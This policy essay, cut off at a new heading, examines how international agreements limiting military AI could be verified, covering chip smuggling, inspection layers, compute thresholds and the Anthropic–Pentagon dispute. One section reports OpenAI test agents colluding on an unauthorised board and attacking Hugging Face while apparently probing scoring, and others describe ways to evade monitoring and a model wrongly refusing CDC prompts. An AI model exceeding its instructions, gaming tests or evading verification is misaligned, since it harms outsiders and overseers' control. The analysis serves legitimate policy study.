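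The November 2026 rule on rented computing power goes further towards restricting by purpose. Its limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it applies to sites that work as one pool as well as to single data centres. A data centre can exceed the limit without a licence if it serves the restricted customers only with "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, and if the exporter reports the arrangement, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Because the same chips could train a language model, this exception tests only purpose, and it relies on the exporter's report.

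According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule deals with customers who hide behind others by presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre can't or won't identify its customers. This reverses the burden of proof, much as "purposes unknown" does in nuclear safeguards. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the authority for all of this, because the Bureau had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules and had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it the power.

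The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable unpublished models, identified by a training-compute threshold. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule abolishes it. General export law can still apply to models. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), governments may control software specially designed for a listed weapon, or any software destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. But software in the public domain is generally exempt, and officials seldom see a transfer made by copying a file.

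The performance limits in US chip export controls shaped what companies sold, but China still legally obtained a great deal of computing power. After the United States tightened the limits, Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China legally imported nearly 18 billion dollars' worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100 chips. The United States restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July.

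Related controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, calculates that even on generous assumptions the Chinese company Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. These figures are projections, and CFR favours keeping the controls, but lithography machines are hard to smuggle because they are large and very few companies supply them.

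The chips themselves are easier to move. Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, and that large operations were under way by early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power and three times what the H20 had supplied. Its 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess of 25% relies on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Alleged cases alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

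Official trade figures provide some independent evidence that chips are being smuggled to China through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could errors in customs records.

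The methods that AI chip smugglers are alleged to have used resemble those of earlier treaty-breakers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Supermicro. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the indictment concerns about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, of which $510 million went on to China. Prosecutors say that the defendants set out substitute servers for auditors to find and moved identification labels onto them. If so, the auditors were relying on labels that the smugglers could move, and needed to check the chips themselves.

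Audits can also be hard to interpret when nobody has cheated. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of the chips, but did not give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

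Until November 2026, much of what Megaspeed did was legal. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent it in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips alone could supply a quarter by the end of 2026. The rule against renting took effect too recently for there to be evidence on whether it works.

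Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of leading Chinese models and found patterns he attributes to training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States forbids companies to export to China. If he is right, a finished model carries a physical trace of the hardware that trained it. But the weights don't show where the chips were, and training on them in Malaysia may have been legal at the time.

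These smuggling estimates measure how many chips were moved and where they went, but not whether the chips served a military purpose. The certificates of non-military use have produced no comparable public evidence of compliance or breach, because the same chip can do both military and non-military work.

### Where a purpose leaves a trace

Purpose rules have worked best where pursuing the forbidden purpose changed something an outsider could measure. A chemical arsenal weighs far more than a pharmacy's stock, a warning radar has to face the missiles it is meant to detect, and plutonium diverted to a bomb is missing from the accounts. Soviet germ warfare research showed no comparable sign until anthrax escaped from a facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and neither did the weapons-design work banned by Section T of the Iran nuclear agreement.

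Comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties is complicated by the fact that only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate. Inspectors might have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme sooner. But the experts who visited Biopreparat's laboratories in 1991 had the access an inspectorate would have given them, and they still heard a protective explanation for almost everything they saw.

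The trace must also be hard to fake. Moving a label from one server to another takes almost no effort, but the Soviet Union could not have turned its radar to face the sky without rebuilding it.

For AI, evidence of intended purpose may exist in the training data, which Baker and colleagues suggested limiting. SIPRI says that arms producers often collect and label their own data, or commission a dataset for a particular product, and that the labels reflect what the makers want the model to do. Thousands of photographs with missile launchers labeled would be hard to explain as data for a civilian product, though a general-purpose model may not need such a collection.

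## Checking what a general-purpose model is used for

Lamberth and Scharre make the main case for restricting military AI by use. They compare AI to electricity, and think a treaty against every military application would be as impractical as nineteenth-century governments agreeing to give up industry. Those governments did regulate particular industrial products, such as submarines and exploding bullets. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states could likewise prohibit some applications of AI, if it is clear which uses are banned and each state can verify that the others comply.

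In the history Lamberth and Scharre review, complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, because a simple rule is easier for both sides to keep. A purpose rule for AI would be one of these less durable rules, and states would choose it mainly because a complete ban is unattainable. Lamberth and Scharre also note that a ban may be easier before armed forces rely on the weapon. Armed forces probably already rely on AI for network defence and image analysis.

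Verification is the harder condition to meet. Two rivals might both want to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch, but Lamberth and Scharre think each would probably be unable to observe whether the other had done so. To check such a rule, or the sample purpose clause, State B would need evidence from inside State A's work.

### The weights and the training data

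Suppose A admits B's inspectors to its data centre and they ask for the model's weights. They would learn almost nothing about its use from them, because A runs identical copies for network defence and AI research. Even with a complete copy, an inspector couldn't tell which job it came from.

Inspectors can check the narrower question of whether a running copy of a model is the one A declared. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If A declares its model's hash, and a device that both sides trust computes the same hash from a running copy, the inspectors know that A has not retrained that copy or swapped it for another. Both sides need to trust the device because it reads the model's weights, and anyone who took a copy of them could run the model. The result also goes out of date quickly, since A can load different weights in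 minutes.

Lamberth and Scharre think the main weakness of software inspections is that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. They consider a device that would monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. But if a state improved its software just before a war for some innocent reason, the alert could convince other states that it was breaking the agreement. They also consider putting the approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, such as read-only memory.

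Unchangeable hardware would suit a narrow program, such as one that steers a drone. It would do little for A's general-purpose model, because A can give the model a new job just by changing its instructions.

The training data is more informative about A's image reader, because the labels show what A wanted it to recognise. This is why the data limit that Baker and colleagues suggest for large military models is appealing.

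Whether inspectors could enforce a data limit depends on how much forbidden data the developer needs. If 5% of the documents in a training collection are about weapons, an inspector who reads 60 documents chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if A hides 1,000 weapons documents among ten billion others, an inspector who reads a million random documents has less than a 10% chance of finding one. A thousand examples may be enough, since researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few.

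A program could search the whole collection, but it would have to recognise data that A had disguised. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool a verifier as an open research problem. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as weapons data. A textbook on aerodynamics helps engineers design both airliners and missiles, and a general-purpose model's training data will include many such books.

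The photographs A used for fine-tuning are also secret, because they would show B how sharp A's satellite pictures are and which of B's hidden sites A has found. A could keep the photographs on a portable drive, fine-tune a model in a few days and then delete the photographs.

Baker and colleagues accept that a smaller model may be enough for narrow military purposes, and such a model might avoid the rule altogether. If a few dozen chips can train an adequate image reader, A could train it in an ordinary office building and keep weapons data out of its declared data centre. A data limit is therefore most useful for large models that a developer has plainly specialised, but an army trying to evade the limit would probably use other models.

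### Prompts, networks and staff

Prompts and outputs are the closest thing to a direct record of how a model is used, but they are also the most sensitive evidence on site. The prompts of A's network defenders describe unrepaired flaws in A's military systems, and the outputs of the image reader show where A is looking. Prompts and outputs also change every second, so a sample from one day is weak evidence of how the model is used the next.

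A could offer to let a program read the prompts and pass on only suspicious ones, which is roughly the filter that Daley wants. Suppose A's copies answer ten million prompts a day, of which 100 are forbidden. The program catches 99% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags one permitted prompt in a thousand. It would flag 99 forbidden prompts and about 10,000 permitted ones a day, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone would have to read the flagged prompts, which would be among A's most sensitive, to find the forbidden ones.

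Many prompts would be ambiguous even then. An order to find a way into a server is a defensive test if A owns the server and an attack if B does. To tell which it is, the inspectors need to know what the agent can reach.

The connections between agents and networks are therefore some of the best evidence of purpose. An agent that repairs A's systems needs access to those systems, but not to B's. If inspectors could confirm that no cable, radio link or stored password led outside, they would have good reason to believe the agents weren't attacking anyone at that moment. But the inspection would also show them a map of A's military networks, which is about the most useful document an attacker could have. And a technician could reconnect the agents in minutes, or carry a copy of the weights to another building.

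Staff and money change much more slowly. A needs months or years to recruit specialists, clear them for secret work and obtain a budget. Job titles, contracts and spending can show whether an organisation exists mainly to repair networks or to break into them. But the records would also give B the names of people it might bribe or blackmail, which A would most want to withhold.

Baker and colleagues' six ways of verifying an agreement include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. These three are the most readily available because they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. AI may weaken all three, because a project that once needed 200 programmers may need only ten people to supervise AI agents, and ten people can keep a secret more easily.

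Such evidence also covers only the copies that A chooses to show. Baker and colleagues separate two tasks, checking that the declared work is what the owner says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. The second task is especially difficult for a purpose rule, because the rule restricts what people do with a model after training, when a secret copy needs relatively few chips. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so hardware controls become much less effective once the model exists.

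### How developers try to control use

AI companies have some experience allowing some uses of a model and blocking others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this for the commercial version of Claude, its general-purpose model. The company trains the model to follow human values, runs software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

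Such controls miss some prohibited uses and block some legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the software gave too little weight to who was asking. The agency presumably had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic then worked with it to provide suitable access.

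Developers have started vetting customers for their strongest cyber models. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to relax the safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive work, such as securing critical software.

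With vetted access, one model can have different permissions for different people, but this does little to reassure a foreign rival. Anthropic also gave government partners access to Mythos, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began to deploy it in April. The NSA protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a Chinese official would not feel safer knowing that it had passed an identity check.

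### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late November 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could still legally exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, and Anthropic was asking the courts to reconsider. The department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws in March. A California court threw out one designation on 27 August. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

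On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

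The dispute between the department and Anthropic was about purpose limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

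On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain the unrestricted model. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

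The two courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws. The California court held that the statute before it covers an adversary who might sabotage a system, that Anthropic was not one, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The appeals court applied a law that refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority thought the department had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling lets the department treat a supplier's restrictions on deployment as a supply chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under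 FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

### What a supplier could tell a rival

The limits on Claude Gov existed only on paper. Neither side disputes this, and it is the most important fact in the case for verification. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits and couldn't see the department's prompts. The software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them, and the scoring can't stop the model from answering. After delivery, the company can't alter the model or shut it down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov while the department was running it.

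If a treaty between the United States and China contained the same two limits, and Chinese inspectors asked Anthropic whether the Pentagon had kept them, the company could honestly answer that it had seen no violations. But it would give that answer whether or not there had been any, so inspectors who began with a 10% suspicion would still have a 10% suspicion. Foreign inspectors would also lack the contract Anthropic had and the Top Secret facility clearance it received after 18 months of vetting.

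A supplier knows which version of a model it delivered, when it delivered it and what the contract allows. Its staff may also hear about particular uses. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a particular military operation. Since Anthropic can't see prompts, the executive must have learned of the operation from people or the press. The Pentagon held the question against Anthropic, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

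The department's own procedure may be a better example for inspectors to follow. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, it and the cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Foreign inspectors might be able to run such tests on an unclassified copy. They would learn what the model can do and what it refuses, but not what the armed forces ask it to do.

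Developers can also limit a model's purpose by training it to refuse certain work. The refusals remain when the weights are moved to a classified network that the developer can't access. Mondaq reports that the appeals court majority thought Claude's training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the delivered model. But the majority saw this as a reason to let the department exclude the product, and Steptoe reports that the department feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. If armed forces won't accept refusals that an American company has trained into a model, they are unlikely to accept refusals designed to reassure China. A state that holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove the refusals.

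The United States has not rejected every limit on use. Hegseth objected to a private company having what he called veto power over the armed forces. The Pentagon's preferred contract, which allows "all lawful uses," would still exclude any use of AI that a ratified treaty prohibited, because that use would no longer be lawful.

The dispute does suggest how hard it would be to agree on the wording. Amodei and a senior Pentagon official exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 to March 2026 without settling the two limits, even though both were citizens of the same country. Those limits mattered mainly to Americans, and a rival would have cared much more about offensive cyber operations, which the contract allowed.

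### When the system departs from its owner's purpose

Everything so far assumes that a system does what its owner intends. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a purpose that even a rival might approve of, when the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

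The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Until then, OpenAI could have told an inspector in good faith that it was only running a test.

The incident is imperfect evidence about military systems, because agents told to hack in a test may be more inclined to attack outsiders than agents told to write repairs. But A would want to run hacking tests on its own defences, and the unsanctioned action that the AI Security Institute reported also came from a routine test.

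Agents that exceed their instructions make a purpose rule fragile because a state can then break it by accident. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that such rules are harder to keep, and give the example of bombing in the Second World War. Britain and Germany entered the war hoping to avoid attacks on each other's cities, and for a time they did. In August 1940 German aircraft got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A government with hundreds of thousands of agents would have many more chances to break a rule by accident than an air force with a few hundred bombers.

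Accidents also make evidence harder to interpret. If an attack on B's military network comes from A's data centre, A may truthfully say that nobody ordered it, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. Logs of the agents' messages could help settle the matter, as they evidently helped METR. However, OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in, and a defence ministry might not.

### Civilian firms and armed forces

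Many of the models that B fears will belong to companies that declare a purely civilian purpose. B's confidence in that declaration depends less on the company's honesty than on whether the armed forces could obtain the model and whether the company could refuse to provide it.

Chinese government policy gives outsiders reason to doubt that a civilian model will stay civilian. Under the strategy of military-civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping made a national priority in the mid-2010s, officials try to move technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi has chaired the commission that directs the strategy since 2017. The National Intelligence Law of the same year requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even if a Chinese laboratory sincerely builds a model for shopping or medicine, an American analyst will still assume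 that the army can have it.

It is less clear how far the strategy has succeeded. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warn American officials against mistaking its ambitions for its results. More recent evidence suggests that private firms do take part. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts with the Chinese armed forces from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract declared no state ownership. These notices show that the armed forces bought something from a company, but not that they can use everything the company makes.

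The same test gives a similar result for the United States. Its armed forces buy general-purpose models from the companies that sell them to the public, and Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 was worth up to 200 million dollars. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The Pentagon has published its terms, so a Chinese analyst doesn't need to suspect a secret arrangement between it and Silicon Valley.

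American companies do have more freedom to refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, criticised the government in public and won in one court. The government threatened to force it to supply Claude but in the end only excluded it, which Anthropic said could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. The dispute also produced a public 59-page judgment describing how the Pentagon obtains and tests its models. Chinese courts have published nothing comparable about the Chinese army. This openness helps a rival learn the rules, but one company's refusal does little to reassure it while others accept the Pentagon's terms.

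Hendrycks and colleagues propose sparing consumer data centres. This depends on B believing that a civilian data centre will stay civilian in a crisis, and neither government has given the other much reason to believe that.

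## Checking how capable a model is

If State A and State B agreed on a capability criterion, B would only have to find out what A's models can do, not guess what A's companies and armed forces want. Inspectors could measure the computing used to train a model, but this is only a proxy for its abilities. Or they could test the finished model, which would more directly measure the abilities B fears but give A many ways to influence the result.

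### Limits on training compute in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, although it may argue that the label doesn't fit its model. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Crossing either threshold only brought extra duties, so a badly chosen number did limited harm. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to reassure a rival.

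A treaty limit would be much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft one for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. Their draft treats training runs as follows:

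| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and uses only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |

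Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to stay in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate a forbidden run would take two years, so a small hidden cluster would be a poor way to break the rule, at least at first.

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using those models. The limit is low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use the amount of computing used in training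 as a proxy.

### Declared runs and hidden ones

Inspectors checking a limit of this kind would face the two tasks that Baker and colleagues set out. For declared work, they need to confirm that A did what it described and that the work obeys the rule. For undeclared work, they need to look for spare computing inside the data centres they know about, and for data centres they don't know about.

A cheat would choose whichever of the four was least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would detect a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A would build the hidden data centre, and the whole system would catch it only roughly 30% of the time.

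Inside a known data centre, inspectors could keep an account of computing, much as nuclear inspectors keep an account of plutonium:

unexplained computing = what the chips could have done − what inspectors have confirmed

Suppose A's data centre has 10,000 H100s that run at half their top speed. In 90 days they perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors can account for 95% of this, the remaining 5% is about 2 × 10²⁴, enough for a run twice as large as the draft agreement allows. The same error wouldn't matter under a limit of 10²⁶.

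Errors of that size are easy to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Without counting the repeats, a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors accepted gaps this large as normal, A could hide other work in them.

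The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for thousands of chips running for months, or roughly 10²⁵ operations with H100s. The draft agreement's limit is ten times lower, so it would need more precise methods.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could do all four jobs alone, so using several would give B a backup if one failed.

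| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved basic software and sign records of the models, code and data they process | Hackers have often broken such features, and the verifier may not trust the chip's maker | Years away, and may require new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Devices copy a random sample of the traffic, which inspectors compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware, and encryption can hide the traffic | Not ready, though weaker versions could fit existing chips |
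| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place, and re-run random parts of the declared work on computers both sides trust | Small violations can hide in the margin of error | Not ready, though the sensors could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
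| Interviews with staff | Inspectors ask narrow questions that both sides agreed in advance | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries find it hard to check the findings | Already in use |

Checks at the chip layer would reveal the most but are probably the furthest from use between the United States and China. Inspectors would rely on features built into the same chips they were checking, and China would have little reason to trust them if an American company had designed them. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD in 2024. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

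Taps and sensors avoid some of this, because the two sides could design simple devices together and take random samples apart to look for tricks. But these devices observe the chips from outside, so the two sides would have to infer what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, yet they expect that states could get round the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Daley's worry that monitoring can also be used for spying is serious here, since declarations would include model weights and training code. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the declarations on computers that both sides guard, and releasing only short results, such as whether a run complied.

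For now, B would therefore depend mostly on people, and a large training project involves many of them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for a version of Gemini. Informants could also report breaches of a compute limit more easily than breaches of a purpose rule, because an engineer may not know what the army will do with a model but will probably notice that a training run is a hundred times larger than the law allows.

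### What inspectors could do within a year

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to develop, assuming that the cheat is a government willing to spend billions. Counting chips by hand, installing cameras and keeping a register could all begin in under a year. They estimate two to four years for chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, and one to five years for re-running parts of declared work. Another method puts a security processor next to an AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. A first version might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. More access can often replace missing technology. If A lets an inspector read the code, the inspector can already tell what most chips are doing.

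The most interesting quick method limits the connections between chips. During large-scale training, groups of chips work on different batches of data and must constantly exchange the resulting adjustments to the weights, but when a finished model answers questions, each group can work almost alone and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing A's code or prompts.

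This arrangement would be attractive to a state in A's position. A's agents could go on patching military networks while B gained some assurance that the chips weren't training a successor. But a pod of 128 H100s at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations alone in about six months, so the pods would help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations but not the lower limit in the draft agreement. The links might also be too slow for the images that A's satellite-image reader needs. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips, which could make the pods less effective.

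None of this helps with chips that A never declared. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, while data centres look much like other industrial buildings from above. Chips made before an agreement are harder to trace because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Smuggling under American export controls suggests that many could escape a new register. The draft agreement would give governments 120 days to find and list every cluster above its limit, which seems very optimistic.

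### How quickly a limit goes out of date

As algorithms improve, even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute gradually loses its effect. If they improve by a factor of g each year, the computing needed after t years to match a model that took C operations today is

C ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that g has averaged about 3 for language models. The table shows what this would mean for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and what would happen if progress were twice as fast.

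| | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match the model after two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Time until a run of 10²⁴ operations matches it | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Time until 16 H100s could match it with a year's work | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |

The last row is the most troubling. After three to five years, a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary office could produce a model as capable as one that now requires a very large data centre. The owner would still be breaking the draft agreement, but inspectors would be unlikely to find out.

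Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They worry more about sudden gains like this than about the average rate of progress, since steady improvement gives the parties time to respond.

The parties could respond by lowering the compute limit. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² after three years to hold ability constant. They would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and inspectors would have to visit universities and small businesses and eventually check home computers. The draft agreement would let its technical body change these thresholds, though either the United States or China could veto a change. It would also ban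 much of the research that makes training more efficient, so the compute limit would rely on a conduct rule to stay useful.

Baker and colleagues are less ambitious because they think it's probably impossible to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely. Verification could instead cover the most advanced models of the day, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On this view, even a limit that lasts only a few years can be worthwhile.

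### What the training total leaves out

Training compute can also be a poor guide to the relative ability of models from the same period. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that adding compute to the later stages of training, where models learn to reason through problems, improved them more than an even larger pre-training run. A treaty limit set between the two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

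A limit on training also doesn't address the growing use of computing for inference, which improved models' results in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend may weaken their proposal. They hope to stop training early enough to avoid limits on running models, which would be more invasive.

Distillation would probably go undetected too. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Passing 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each through a model with 100 billion weights ten times would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the amount at which the draft agreement would require a report. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so if the agreement froze the strongest models, a state that was behind could use distillation to approach them but not overtake them.

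### Testing a finished model

The alternative is to measure ability directly. A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a particular harm, such as breaking into defended networks. Specialists write tasks that an AI system would have to complete to cause that harm, and run the model on each task several times. They then try to raise its score by switching off its refusals, giving it better tools and more computing power, or training it further on similar tasks. They compare the result with a level fixed in advance, such as the performance of human experts.

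Scher and Thiergart say that an evaluation between rivals has to examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it claims to measure. The first two are largely engineering problems. A hash could show that the testers have the right weights. Protecting the secrets is harder, because A doesn't want to hand over its weights and B doesn't want to hand over its questions, which A could use to train the model to fail the test.

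Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that is meant to solve this. Both sides inspect and approve a program. A supplies encrypted weights, and B supplies encrypted questions. The chip runs only the approved program and releases only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. The less the program releases, the less B learns about why a model failed.

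Measurement is the weakest part. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluations is still at an early stage, with no reliable way to know which abilities to test for or whether testers have found everything a model can do.

### Why a rival might distrust the result

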